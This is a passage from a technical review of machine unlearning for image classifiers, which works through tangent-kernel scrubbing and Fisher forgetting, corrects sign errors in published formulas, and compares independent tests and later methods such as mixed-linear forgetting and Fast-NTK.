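removes the part of any vector that a combination of retained gradients could produce. Applying P to the shift leaves it unchanged, since it has no such part. But applying P to the difference between the two formulas removes every term in Jᵀ and leaves

w′ − w = −PGᵀb

Next we need b. The retrained model's output on the forget set differs from the targets by

V = u − GJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e

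The model trained on everything has no error there, so going from the retrained weights to the trained ones must change the forgotten outputs by V. This gives GPGᵀb = V, and therefore b = MV, where

M = (GPGᵀ)⁻¹ = (GGᵀ − GJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹JGᵀ)⁻¹

The complete shift is

w′ − w = −PGᵀMV

V is the error that the retrained model would make on the forget set. If training on the retained examples alone is enough for the network to give the right answer for a forgotten image, V is zero for that image. If V is zero for the whole forget set, the weights do not need to change.

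MV lists the coefficients that the original training gave to the forgotten gradients. Subtracting GᵀMV alone would remove those gradients from the weights, but the retained gradients would keep the coefficients they got from training with the forgotten examples. The projection P corrects those coefficients. M is large when the forgotten gradients are almost linear combinations of the retained ones, because little of the forgotten gradients then remains after the projection.

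### Checking the signs

Golatkar and colleagues' formula has a plus sign in front of PGᵀMV and another inside V, where the derivation above has minus signs. A small example shows that the minus signs are correct.

In a small example, a model has three weights that start at (0, 0, 0), where every output is zero. The retained example has gradient (1, 0, 0) and target 1. The forgotten example has gradient (1, 1, 0) and target 3. Training on both requires w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 3, which gives (1, 2, 0). Training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0, 0), so the shift to the retrained weights must be (0, −2, 0).

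P removes the first coordinate, so the forgotten gradient becomes (0, 1, 0). M is 1. The retrained model predicts 1 for the forgotten example, whose target is 3, so V is 2. The shift is −(0, 1, 0) × 1 × 2 = (0, −2, 0), as required. Using the unprojected gradient with the same M and V would have moved the weights to (−1, 0, 0) and changed the retained prediction from 1 to −1.

With the signs as printed, V is 3 + 1 = 4 and the shift is (0, 4, 0). The weights move to (1, 6, 0), where the prediction for the forgotten example is 7, while the retrained model predicts 1.

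One error is at the start of the proof, where the linearised solution uses outputs minus targets but omits the minus sign that Lee and colleagues put in front. This reverses the direction of the whole shift. The other is in the final line, which changes the sign of the second term in V, although the line before has it right. Correcting only V would give (0, 2, 0), which still moves the model away from the answer. The supplement that Golatkar and colleagues published with the conference paper contains the same errors.

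Two later papers, *Fast-NTK* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) and *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), copy the plus sign inside V and also invert the forget set's kernel where the retain set's kernel belongs. With 900 retained and 100 forgotten images, as in one experiment in *The Unseen Threat*, the matrices being multiplied have incompatible sizes. Both papers also measure the differences between targets and outputs at the trained weights. These differences are almost zero for a model that fits its data, so the formula taken literally would barely move the weights.

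These mistakes probably did not affect the experiments. Hsu and colleagues ran the original code. In the original experiments, scrubbing moved the model's outputs closer to the retrained model's, which would be unlikely if the shift were reversed. But anyone who implements the printed equation will get the wrong answer.

### When forgotten and retained examples resemble each other

If the forgotten gradient is instead (1, 0.01, 0), the two examples have nearly identical gradients. With the targets still at 1 and 3, fitting both requires w₂ = 200, because a change in the second weight now has only a hundredth of its previous effect on the output. The retrained solution is still (1, 0, 0), so the shift is (0, −200, 0), and M has grown from 1 to 10,000.

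A shift this large is correct for the linear model only if training runs forever. The kernel matrix for these two examples has eigenvalues of about 2 and 0.00005, and gradient descent fits the part of the targets along each eigenvector at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would take about two million steps to fit 63% of the slower part. A real training run would stop long before that, at a much smaller value of w₂.

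Damping of 0.01 on the diagonal of the kernel changes the answer completely:

| | Trained on both | Retrained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | (1, 200, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −200, 0) |
| Damping of 0.01 | (1.985, 1.005, 0) | (0.990, 0, 0) | (−0.995, −1.005, 0) |

The damped model no longer fits both targets and predicts about 2 for each example, halfway between them. With damping, P is no longer an exact projection and does not remove all of the retained gradient, so the shift now changes the first weight as well. This change is appropriate because the forgotten example had pulled the retained prediction up from 1 to 2.

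However, the damped shift is correct only for a model whose training ended at the damped solution. Suppose training had instead reached (1, 200, 0). Adding the damped shift would then move the prediction for the retained example from 1 to almost 0 and leave the prediction for the forgotten example at about 2. A user who raises the damping until the numbers look reasonable can therefore damage what the model learned from the retained data.

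The damping constant has to match the weight decay used in training. Weight decay that penalises the squared distance from the starting weights w₀ produces exactly the damped solution, with the penalty's strength as the damping constant. Golatkar and colleagues therefore add their weight-decay coefficient of 0.1 to the diagonal of the kernel. As with Fisher noise, the right constant depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average. If training minimises the average loss over 500 images, a coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a damping constant of 0.1 × 500 = 50 for an unscaled kernel.

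Such resemblance is likely when the forget set is a random part of a class and the rest of the class stays. In the extreme case, a forgotten image also appears in the retain set, so the projection removes its gradient entirely and M doesn't exist without damping.

### What the method needed in practice

The derivation assumes squared error, gradients that never change and training that runs to convergence. To bring real networks close enough to these assumptions, Golatkar and colleagues changed how they trained the original model in several ways, before any request to forget data.

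As in their experiments with Fisher forgetting, they started from a pretrained network and froze the running averages in the batch-normalisation layers. During fine-tuning, they used weight decay towards the pretrained weights rather than the usual zero. This form of weight decay keeps the network in the region where the linear approximation is good. Its coefficient was 0.1, which is 200 times the value they used in pretraining.

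An owner who trained a model in the ordinary way can't make these changes afterwards. The experiments therefore support the method for models prepared for scrubbing in advance, but are weaker evidence that it works on other trained classifiers.

For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the theory requires the Hessian of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, a measure of curvature that describes how the error signal changes with the outputs. Golatkar and colleagues found that replacing this Hessian with the identity matrix worked better, which amounts to treating the loss as a squared error. They suggest that the true Hessian is misleading when the softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, saturates. For example, if a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.999, the curvature is only about 0.001, although it may be far larger earlier in training.

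They also computed the gradients at the trained weights, because they found these gave a better direction than gradients at the pretrained weights. If the network were linear, both would give the same answer, so the difference is a sign that the gradients changed during fine-tuning. The formula still needs the weights from the start of training, because without them it loses its information about the null space.

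Even with these corrections, the linear model predicted roughly the right direction but too small a movement. Golatkar and colleagues suspect that the continuous training in the theory is hard to match to the discrete steps of stochastic gradient descent. They correct the length with a "trapezium trick". The two linearised end points, with and without the forget set, form the short parallel side of an isosceles trapezium, and the two real end points form the long side. The distance between the real end points is then

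‖w′ − w‖ = ‖w′_lin − w_lin‖ + 2 sin α ‖w_lin − w‖

where the subscript marks a linearised end point and α is the angle by which the sloping sides lean outwards. If the linearised end points are 1 apart and the sloping sides have length 2 and lean outwards by 30 degrees, the corrected shift has length 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

Three corners of the trapezium, the two linearised end points and the original model, are known without retraining. The fourth, the retrained model, is inferred from symmetry. This assumes that the linear model's error is the same size with and without the forget set, which is plausible when the forget set is small and less so when removing it changes training a lot. The trick changes only the length of the shift, so any error in its direction remains.

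Finally, the method adds Fisher noise with covariance λF⁻¹ to hide what the shift misses. Users therefore still have to choose the noise scale λ as well as the settings for the shift.

### Results on 500 images

Golatkar and colleagues built small datasets from CIFAR-10 and a collection of celebrity faces, with 500 training images split evenly across five classes. The forget set was 25 images drawn at random from one class, and the other 75 images of that class stayed in the retain set. They tested All-CNN and ResNet-18, fine-tuned each model until it made no errors on its training data, and ran every experiment three times. The supplement adds tests on TinyImageNet, whose images are more varied.

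For each measure, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of the retrained models as a target band. The kernel method's results fell within the band on errors, relearning time and a membership inference attack, and they report similar behaviour across the datasets and networks. Fisher forgetting could forget as much only with higher errors on the retain and test sets, and it sometimes made the forgotten images look less like training data than they would to a retrained model. Fine-tuning the original model on the retain set performed poorly on all the measures.

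Fisher forgetting adds noise of the same form, so the shift is the main difference between the two methods when they are compared. In a more direct test of the shift, the researchers moved the weights in a straight line from the original to the scrubbed values and measured how far the outputs were from the retrained model's. On the forget set, the gap shrank along the way and was smallest at the scrubbed weights, while on the retain set it was small from the start and hardly changed, as expected from the projection P.

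The target band is a fairly coarse test, however. With 25 forgotten images, each image changes the error by four percentage points, so a scrubbed model could classify a few images differently from a retrained one and still fall within the band. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much retrained models vary.

### How much a query can reveal

The information bound in Fisher forgetting covers a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights. Many attackers are black-box attackers, who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. They cannot observe differences in the null space, so a bound that counts those differences overstates the danger these attackers pose.

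Golatkar and colleagues derive a separate bound for a fixed set of queries. When the noise on the weights is small, the outputs respond to it almost linearly, so Gaussian noise on the weights produces approximately Gaussian noise on the outputs. If A contains the output gradients for the queries and Σ is the covariance of the weight noise, the outputs have covariance C = AΣAᵀ. Let C′ be the corresponding covariance for the retrained model with its own noise, Δf the difference between the two models' outputs before noise, and k the number of outputs. The KL divergence between the two sets of outputs is

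½[ΔfᵀC′⁻¹Δf + tr(CC′⁻¹) − log|CC′⁻¹| − k]

Its average over forget sets and random seeds is an upper bound on the information that the queries reveal. The paper leaves out the factor of ½, which doubles the bound but keeps it valid. The main text also prints the logarithm with a plus sign, while the proof has the correct minus. With the plus sign, the bound would be negative if, for example, the scrubbed model's outputs had the same mean as the retrained model's but half the noise variance.

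The three-weight model shows why the black-box bound can be much smaller. Suppose scrubbing leaves the weights at (1, 0, 5), retraining gives (1, 0, 0), and both models receive noise of variance 1 on every weight. For an attacker who can read the weights, the bound is ½ × 5² = 12.5 nats. A query with gradient (1, 0, 0) gives the same output from both models before noise, so it reveals nothing. For a query with gradient (1, 0, 0.1), the outputs differ by 0.5 before noise, which reveals about 0.12 nats. A query with gradient (0, 0, 1) reveals the full 12.5 nats.

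The bound therefore depends heavily on the queries. In the experiments, queries from the forget set revealed more than those from the retain or test sets. Golatkar and colleagues warn that an attacker could design an input for which the retrained model's output barely responds to its weights. The noise on that output would be tiny, so even a small difference between the models would be easy to detect.

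At the same test error, the bound for one query was orders of magnitude below the white-box bound. This result does not extend to an attacker with unlimited queries, because each new query can expose another direction in weight space. The paper leaves open whether enough well-chosen queries would reveal as much as the weights themselves. An owner needs a retrained model to calculate either bound, as with Fisher forgetting.

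### Data and memory

The method needs every retained example with its label, the trained weights, and the pretrained weights that training started from. Golatkar and colleagues note that retraining can be impossible because the retained data may no longer be available, but their own calculation would then be impossible too, unless someone had saved the gradients.

With 475 retained images and five classes, the kernel is a square matrix with 475 × 5 = 2,375 rows. It has about 5.6 million entries and takes up 23 megabytes at four bytes each. For all of CIFAR-10, the kernel has 500,000 rows and takes up about 1 terabyte. With 100 classes and the same number of images, it would take up 100 terabytes. Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of rows, so inverting the full CIFAR-10 kernel would take about nine million times as long as inverting the small one.

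The gradients take up even more space. Li, Hsu and colleagues identify the matrix of output gradients as the main obstacle because it has a column for every weight. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the 2,375 rows for the small retain set would occupy about 105 gigabytes, and the rows for all of CIFAR-10 about 22 terabytes. P has a row and a column for every weight, so the full matrix would be larger still, but storing its factors and multiplying them in turn is enough.

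Retraining takes little compute at the scale of these experiments. An epoch on 475 images takes only four steps at the batch size of 128 that Golatkar and colleagues used, while computing the kernel requires five output gradients per image, roughly the gradient work of five epochs. Golatkar and colleagues describe the experiments as a validation of the theory and say the method is not ready for production use. Li, Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 8 million weights and 500 images, so they restricted the calculation to a small share of the weights.

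## Independent tests of Fisher forgetting and tangent-kernel scrubbing

Other research groups have had much worse results with Fisher forgetting than Golatkar and colleagues reported. It reduced some networks to chance accuracy and left others almost unchanged. Tangent-kernel scrubbing has had less independent testing because it takes a lot of computing resources. In the most detailed test, it did well at forgetting half a class but ruined the network when the whole class had to be forgotten. Few of these tests met the conditions that Golatkar and colleagues set, so a bad result is not always evidence against the method tested.

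### Networks reduced to guessing

Foster and colleagues ran Fisher forgetting on ResNet-18 in all three forgetting scenarios. The table gives accuracy on the retained data, and the "guessing" column gives the accuracy from picking one of the remaining classes at random. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with the images sorted into 20 broad classes.

| Request | Guessing | Original | Retrained | Fisher | Retraining time | Fisher time |
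|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, one class | 5.3% | 82.69% | 82.11% | 5.76% | 441 s | 5,871 s |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 1.0% | 76.27% | 72.83% | 1.18% | 1,805 s | 28,744 s |
| CIFAR-20, one subclass | 5.0% | 82.54% | 81.54% | 5.20% | 453 s | 6,154 s |
| CIFAR-10, 100 random images | 10.0% | 90.71% | 91.45% | 12.74% | 308 s | 3,225 s |

In both whole-class tests, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0%, the same as for the retrained model. This is not evidence of selective forgetting, because a network that has lost nearly everything it learned will seldom recognise the forgotten class either. The damage is easier to see when the forgotten images were chosen at random. The retrained model classified 94.10% of them correctly, the scrubbed model 11.85%, and the original model 95.30%, so doing no unlearning would have matched retraining far better.

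Foster and colleagues cite an earlier test with the same outcome. Using Fisher forgetting to remove one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes cut accuracy on the other nine from 77.86% to 10.85% in ResNet-18, and from 82.64% to 7.61% in All-CNN. Guessing among nine classes gives 11.1%. Golatkar and colleagues had also used a small version of All-CNN, so an unfamiliar type of network alone does not explain the difference.

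Fisher forgetting's long running times probably come from the implementation. In the tests by Foster and colleagues, it took about 300 seconds per class on datasets with 10, 20 and 100 classes, as one would expect if the code computes a separate gradient for every possible label of every image. Drawing one random label per image, as Kunstner and colleagues recommend, should cut the total time to roughly 300 seconds, no longer than retraining took in any of the four tests.

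### A network that hardly changed

Becker and Liebig trained small fully connected networks on 100 images per class from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10 in greyscale. They repeated the training from 20 random starting points and tried to make each network forget between 1% and 100% of one class.

After Fisher forgetting, the MNIST networks still classified every forgotten image correctly, and test accuracy stayed at 87%. Retraining without any images of the digit 3 lowered accuracy on those images to 0%, and retraining without 80 of the 100 lowered it to 57%. Becker and Liebig tried several noise scales and got the same result each time.

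They attribute the result to the clipping of Fisher values, a safeguard for nearly unused weights that they kept from the original implementation. But clipping explains the result only if it also limits the noise after scaling, because otherwise a large enough noise scale would still have damaged the network. The paper doesn't list the noise scales, so they may all have been too small to cause damage.

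The experiment was mainly meant to test a measure of forgetting that needs no retrained model. For each forgotten example, the measure sums the squared gradients of the correct label's log-probability over all weights. The score is the reciprocal of the average of these sums across the forgotten examples. Training raises the score, because gradients shrink as the network fits the data, so forgetting should lower it.

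Fisher forgetting lowered the score slightly, even though the predictions stayed the same. This can happen because the score depends on the model's confidence. At the output of a two-way classifier, a correct label with probability 0.99 has a squared gradient of 0.0001 and a score of 10,000. At a probability of 0.9, the score is 100, but the prediction is still correct. A lower score is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. Becker and Liebig also found that the score went up as they removed more data with another method, which reverses stored training updates.

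### Half a class and a whole class

Foster and colleagues left tangent-kernel scrubbing out of their tests because it required too much computation. Hsu and colleagues tested it alongside Fisher forgetting and nine other existing methods. For these two methods, they used a ResNet-18 and 1,000 training images, 200 from each of five CIFAR-10 classes. They tested forgetting half of one class and forgetting all of it. They used the original code and settings for both methods and ran each experiment three times.

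| Request | Model | Accuracy on retain set | Error on forget set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a class | Original | 99.93% | 0.00% | 95.37% |
| | Retrained | 99.96% | 8.33% | 94.80% |
| | Fisher | 92.67% | 12.67% | 88.80% |
| | Tangent kernel | 99.93% | 7.00% | 95.37% |
| Whole class | Original | 99.92% | 0.00% | 95.25% |
| | Retrained | 99.79% | 100.00% | 93.33% |
| | Fisher | 93.75% | 14.33% | 89.12% |
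| | Tangent kernel | 25.00% | 100.00% | 25.00% |

When the task was to forget half a class, tangent-kernel scrubbing came close to retraining on all three measures. It did less well against a membership inference attack, which flagged 84% of the forgotten images as training data, compared with 73% for the retrained model and 95% for the original. Hsu and colleagues averaged the gap from the retrained model over these four measures, and tangent-kernel scrubbing had the smallest average of the 11 existing methods, at 3.23 points. They miscalculated the attack gap for six of the others, but correcting the errors does not change which method comes first. Their new method had an average gap of 2.60 points, too small an advantage to mean much with three runs.

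Fisher forgetting had an average gap of 9.49 points, worse than the 7.82 for the original model with no unlearning. Error on the retain set rose to about 7%, close to the 8% that Golatkar and colleagues reported for 100 CIFAR-10 images. In this scenario, the independent test largely confirms their result.

When a whole class was removed with Fisher forgetting, Golatkar and colleagues reported 100% error on that class, but Hsu and colleagues found only 14%. Hsu and colleagues used the original method and settings, so the most likely explanation is that the noise scale did not suit the new network and dataset.

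Tangent-kernel scrubbing removed the forgotten class but also ruined accuracy on the four remaining classes. Those classes are equally large, so an accuracy of exactly 25.00% in every run suggests that the network gave the same answer for every image. Such a collapse cannot happen in the linear model behind the method, because an exact shift of any length leaves the retained outputs unchanged. Either the network stopped behaving linearly over such a long shift, or damping left too much of the retained gradients in the shift. The added noise is a less likely cause, because Fisher forgetting adds noise of the same form and kept 93.75% accuracy.

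The collapsed network also took 9.67 epochs to relearn the forgotten class, while the retrained network took one, so slow relearning can reflect general damage to the network.

### Are slightly altered images still recognised?

Hsu and colleagues also asked whether a network that has unlearned an image still recognises near-copies of it. They call this residual knowledge. For a forgotten image x with correct label y, they add small random changes to get x′ and compare the unlearned model m with a retrained model a:

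r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y]

They estimate both probabilities from 100 altered copies of each image and average r over the forget set. If the unlearned model recognises 90 copies of an image and the retrained model recognises 60, r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains information about the image that the retrained model lacks.

For tangent-kernel scrubbing, the average ratio was above 1. With noise of about 8 brightness levels out of 255, the scrubbed network recognised 79% of the altered copies, the retrained one 69% and the original 86%. The ratio also stayed above 1 when an attack algorithm altered the images instead of random noise. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which ignores higher-order terms, but they report no experiment that isolates this cause. The network scrubbed by Fisher forgetting recognised fewer than 60%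 of the copies at the same noise level. This may reflect better forgetting, but a generally damaged network would also perform poorly on noisy images.

Hsu and colleagues compare each method with one retrained model, whose own score is 1 by definition. They omit an important control, a second model retrained with a different random seed. Two retrained models would also disagree on some altered images, and averaging ratios exaggerates this disagreement. For example, if the first model recognises 90 altered copies of one image and 60 of another, and the second recognises 60 and 90, both recognise 150 in total, but the average ratio is (1.5 + 0.67)/2 = 1.08.

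The same problem affects the share of images with a ratio above 1, which reached 48% for tangent-kernel scrubbing. Even if the two models were interchangeable, the expected share could be nearly half. The difference between 79% and 69% is better evidence because it does not depend on averaging ratios, but it also needs to be compared with the normal variation between retrained models.

Hsu and colleagues also argue mathematically that disagreement near a given input is inevitable in high dimensions. Their proof treats inputs as points on a sphere, where almost every point lies close to any region that covers half the surface. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, all but about a ten-millionth of a unit sphere lies within 0.1 of such a region. The proof assumes that the two models disagree on at least half the sphere, but the tangent-kernel and retrained networks disagreed only 9% of the time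 on the forgotten images.

### Did the tests meet the methods' conditions?

Golatkar and colleagues developed both methods for pretrained networks whose final weights would be similar whether or not the forget set was included in training. Tests of Fisher forgetting vary widely in how closely they matched these conditions.

| Test | Starting weights | Noise scale | Exponent | Forget set, share of training data |
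|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.2% to 5% |
| Earlier test on CIFAR-10 | Random | Not reported | Not reported | 10% |
| Becker and Liebig | Random | Several, not listed | −1/2 | 0.1% to 10% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Pretrained | Original authors' setting | −1/2 | 10% or 20% |

Accuracy after scrubbing depends on the amount of noise and on how sensitive the trained network is to it, so a lack of pretraining does not by itself explain why networks collapsed. If the retrained weights are far from the original ones and the noise stays the same, the method hides too little information about the forgotten data, but the network's accuracy doesn't suffer.

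The collapsed networks therefore received too much noise. As the noise scale approaches zero, the scrubbed model approaches the original and its full accuracy, so less noise would have preserved more accuracy. The scale from the original experiments may well be too large for a full-size ResNet-18, since the damage grows with the number of weights. These tests show that a bad setting can ruin a network's accuracy, but not whether a better one would have worked.

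Foster and colleagues' comparison was also uneven. They tuned their own method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, with 50 runs of an automated search on two of the classes in their tests, but report no tuning for Fisher forgetting. They describe the noise in Fisher forgetting as depending on each weight's importance to the forget set relative to the retain set, whereas in the original method it depends on the retain set alone. If their code followed their description, they tested a different method from the original.

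Hsu and colleagues came closest to the original conditions, but their retrained model is a poor standard. They write in the main text that they trained both models from scratch, but in the appendix that they first pretrained on all of CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 images. CIFAR-10 contains the images to be forgotten, so the "retrained" model had very probably trained on them already. Golatkar and colleagues rule out this kind of overlap. The overlap probably makes the original and retrained models more alike, and it may explain part of the attack's 73% score on the retrained model.

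The original model was also fine-tuned for 25 epochs and the retrained one for 100, so some of the difference between them is unrelated to the forget set. The paper does not report whether fine-tuning used weight decay towards the pretrained weights or froze the normalisation averages, as the original tangent-kernel experiments did.

Golatkar and colleagues could answer many of these results by pointing to the conditions they stated. They left forgetting without pretraining as an open problem and presented the noise scale as a trade-off for the user to set. They tested tangent-kernel scrubbing by removing 25 of 500 images. Removing a whole class changes training far more, so the collapse in that case falls outside the range they tested.

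The reply that independent tests used poor settings is weakest for Fisher forgetting on half a class. That test used a pretrained network and the method's original code, and the overlap in the data should have made the task easier. The network still lost seven points of accuracy on the retained images. The original experiments showed similar damage, so poor settings in later tests cannot explain it.

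The reply also leaves a practical problem for both methods. Model owners can detect a collapse by checking accuracy on retained images, and could then reduce the noise or shorten the shift. But they cannot tell whether the milder setting still forgets enough without a retrained model for comparison.

A fairer test would start from a network pretrained on separate data, try a wide range of noise scales and compare the results with several retrained models. If every noise scale that produced enough forgetting also seriously damaged the network, Fisher forgetting would have failed under the conditions it was designed for. For tangent-kernel scrubbing, the same test could increase the forget set from a few images to a whole class and record the size at which accuracy on the retained images begins to fall.

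## Linearised networks and smaller kernels

Tangent-kernel scrubbing has two main weaknesses. An ordinary network is not linear in its weights, and the kernel becomes too large beyond a few hundred images. One remedy is to train a model that is linear in its weights, which makes the Newton step correct. Another is to compute the kernel over a small share of the weights. Several newer methods use a kernel only to choose training targets or predict later changes, and do the unlearning by gradient descent.

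### Training a model that is linear from the start

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, divide the data into core data, which they assume will never have to be forgotten, and user data, which may be. They train a ResNet-50 image classifier on the core data in the ordinary way, which gives the core weights w_c. Then they freeze those weights and use the linearised network as the model:

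f(x; w_c) + ∇f(x; w_c) · u

Only the user weights u learn from the user data. With n examples and labels y, they minimise

L(u) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(x; w_c) + ∇f(x; w_c) · u − y‖² + (μ/2)‖u‖²

This loss is exactly quadratic in u. The model in use is already linear, so it avoids the error that tangent-kernel scrubbing introduces when it approximates a trained non-linear network with a linear one.

The penalty μ also deals with the null-space problem. In the earlier example with two weights that had to add up to 4, a Newton step from (4, 0) left the weights unchanged. With a penalty of 0.01 in the loss, the gradient there becomes (0.04, 0), and the step of (−2.01, +1.99) leads to (1.99, 1.99), the unique minimum of the penalised retain loss.

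To forget, the method takes the Newton step and adds noise:

u → u − H⁻¹g + noise

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the penalised loss on the retain set. H is too large to store, so Golatkar and colleagues find v = H⁻¹g by minimising ½vᵀHv − gᵀv with stochastic gradient descent. This needs only products of the form ∇f · v, which a modified forward pass can compute with about twice the usual computation. They calculate g exactly over the whole retain set and estimate the curvature term from small batches. Estimating both from batches, which is equivalent to fine-tuning on the retain set, gave a higher test error and left more information about the forgotten data in the network.

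The printed formulas contain two slips. They use the Hessian of all the user data instead of the retain set's, and they sum the Hessian over examples although the loss is an average. In the example of fitting one value to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average retain-set gradient is 2 and the average curvature is 1, which gives the correct step of −2. Dividing by the summed curvature of 3 would give −0.67.

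Unlike Fisher noise, this noise has the same standard deviation for every weight. Golatkar and colleagues recommend a scale σ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, but they define σ in two ways. In the forgetting step, they multiply standard normal noise by σ², while for the retrained model σ² is the variance. At σ = 10⁻³, the standard deviation is therefore 10⁻⁶ under the first definition and 10⁻³ under the second.

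They also prove an upper bound on the information that remains after a series of equally large requests:

[γ^τ c₀(c₁r²/σ² + d) + c₂/(Bσ²)] / [1 − (1 + α)γ^τ]

In this formula, τ is the number of solver steps, B the batch size, r the share of data in each request and d the number of weights. c₀, c₁, c₂ and α are positive constants. The bound does not grow with the number of requests. More solver steps shrink the first term, but the second remains because each batch gives a noisy estimate.

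The rate of shrinkage is γ = 1 − μ²/β², where β is the largest curvature. If β were 1 and μ were 0.0005, a value used in the experiments, halving γ^τ would take 2.8 million steps, whereas three passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 take about 2,300. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a few passes were enough, and the evidence that they were comes from experiments.

### What the linear model achieved and what it costs

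Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets, removing a random 10% of the training images in ten successive requests. The scrubbed models came close to retrained ones on error rates, relearning time, output differences and a membership inference attack, while models scrubbed with Fisher noise did not. The method also did well at removing a whole class from each of two datasets.

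Computing each step took two or three passes over the data, while retraining the user weights took 50, which gives a speed-up of 16 to 25 times. The listed settings use four passes for three of the six collections, which reduces the speed-up to 12.5 times for those three.

The linear model was about as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned network, but that comparison used a penalty of only 0.00001, while the forgetting experiments used 0.0005 or 0.001. Golatkar and colleagues found that a larger penalty makes forgetting easier and eventually lowers accuracy, so the comparison does not show how accurate the models in the forgetting experiments were.

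The assumption about core data is demanding. For the aircraft and bird collections, the core data included a random 30% of the task's own training images. If someone later asked to delete one of those images, the owner would have to retrain the core network and then the user weights. In return, the owner can delete all the user data simply by setting u to zero.

A model's owner also has to choose a linearised design before training. Golatkar and colleagues linearised only the final layers, changed the network's activation function and multiplied the target labels by 5. The model they retrained for comparison was linear too, so matching it does not mean matching an ordinary network retrained without the forget set.

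In this method the linearisation performs the unlearning. It makes the Newton step valid, and nobody has to compute a kernel matrix.

### Estimating curvature without the retain set

The Newton step still needs the retained data to calculate the curvature. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, try to estimate it from the trained weights and the forget set alone. If training has converged, the retain-set gradient is the negative of the forget-set gradient g_f. A small change of weights δ then changes the retain loss by

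ΔL_r ≈ ½δᵀHδ − g_fᵀδ

Measuring ΔL_r for many random changes would reveal H, but that takes the retained data. Ahmed and colleagues substitute the change in the loss on the forget set, ΔL_f. They then look for the positive semi-definite matrix X that minimises the average of

(½δᵀXδ − g_fᵀδ − ΔL_f)²

They argue that the substitution is reasonable because both loss changes are close to zero when δ is small. But the curvature term shrinks even faster than the loss changes do, and the two losses have opposite gradients. Expanding ΔL_f as g_fᵀδ + ½δᵀH_fδ, where H_f is the forget set's Hessian, turns the bracket into

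½δᵀ(X − H_f)δ − 2g_fᵀδ

When δ is Gaussian, the average square of this expression is smallest at X = H_f. With enough random changes, the procedure therefore recovers the curvature of the forget set, not of the retain set. In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, it gives a curvature of 1 instead of 3, so the step moves the fitted value from 4 to −2 instead of to 2.

The estimate can still be useful if the forget set is a random sample, because the set's average curvature then resembles that of the remaining data. In that case, the owner only needs to know the relative sizes of the two sets to scale the step. The experiments all use random forget sets, and removing a whole class would be a much harder test.

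According to Ahmed and colleagues, if ΔL_r and ΔL_f never differ by more than ε, the error in the estimated Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most 2ε√d/(2 + d), where d is the number of weights. They conclude that the estimate improves as d grows. That would follow if ε stayed fixed, but their random changes to the weights get longer as d grows. If the two curvatures differ by c in every direction, the loss changes differ by about cd/2, and the bound becomes roughly c√d, which grows with d. The proof also assumes that a function lying between two others must reach its minimum at a point between theirs, which is not true in general.

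A second theorem bounds the retain-set gradient left after the step, but it relies on a formula for the exact Hessian and omits the error from estimating it. With squared-error loss, the formula gives zero however bad the estimate is. So neither theorem gives an owner much assurance.

The experimental results are more encouraging. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-18 with its last few layers linearised, after removing 15% of the training data. For comparison, the second column shows the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's final features, after removing 10% of the data.

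| Dataset | Final-layer classifier, retrained | Linearised network, retrained | Newton step, true curvature | Newton step, estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 86.3% | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.0% | 63.1% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| Stanford Dogs | 59.3% | 73.6% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| Caltech-256 | 54.4% | 60.3% | 61.3% | 58.4% |

Linearising several layers gave much better accuracy than training only the last one, which supports the mixed-linear design. The step with estimated curvature came within 1.7 to 3.5 points of retraining. The resulting model correctly classified 93.5% of the retained CIFAR-10 images and 86.7% of the forgotten ones, close to the retrained model's 93.6% and 87.7%. This is good evidence that it no longer treated the forgotten images as training data.

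On the dog photographs, even the Newton step with the true curvature fell 4.6 points short of retraining. That step is exact for this model, so either the solver stopped too early or the original training had not converged.

The final-layer classifier was more fragile. It scored 14 points below a retrained model when 15% of CIFAR-10 was removed, compared with 2 points below when 10% was removed. Using 250 random changes instead of 1,000 lowered its test accuracy from 72% to 57%. With 512 features, the Hessian has 131,328 separate entries, so even 1,000 measurements leave most of it undetermined.

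### Computing the kernel over a few weights

Fast-NTK, by Li and colleagues, keeps the full kernel shift but applies it to only 0.05–4.88% of the weights. In convolutional networks, these are the scale and offset of each batch-normalisation channel. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, they are prompts, short learned vectors added to the attention layers. The method changes only these weights, both when fine-tuning on the new task and later when forgetting.

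For a transformer with 88 million weights and 4,500 retained images in ten classes, the full gradients would take up about 16 terabytes. Restricting them to 0.05% of the weights reduces this to 8 gigabytes. The kernel matrix takes up another 8 gigabytes with or without this restriction.

Li and colleagues tested only the removal of whole classes. The table shows accuracy on the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes, with 500 training images per class.

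| Network | Share of weights | Before unlearning | Fast-NTK | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 4.88% | 84.12% | 80.76% | 85.27% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.51% | 77.22% | 76.84% | 78.98% |
| ViT-Small | 0.11% | 94.78% | 94.59% | 94.29% |
| ViT-Base | 0.05% | 87.07% | 89.30% | 88.19% |

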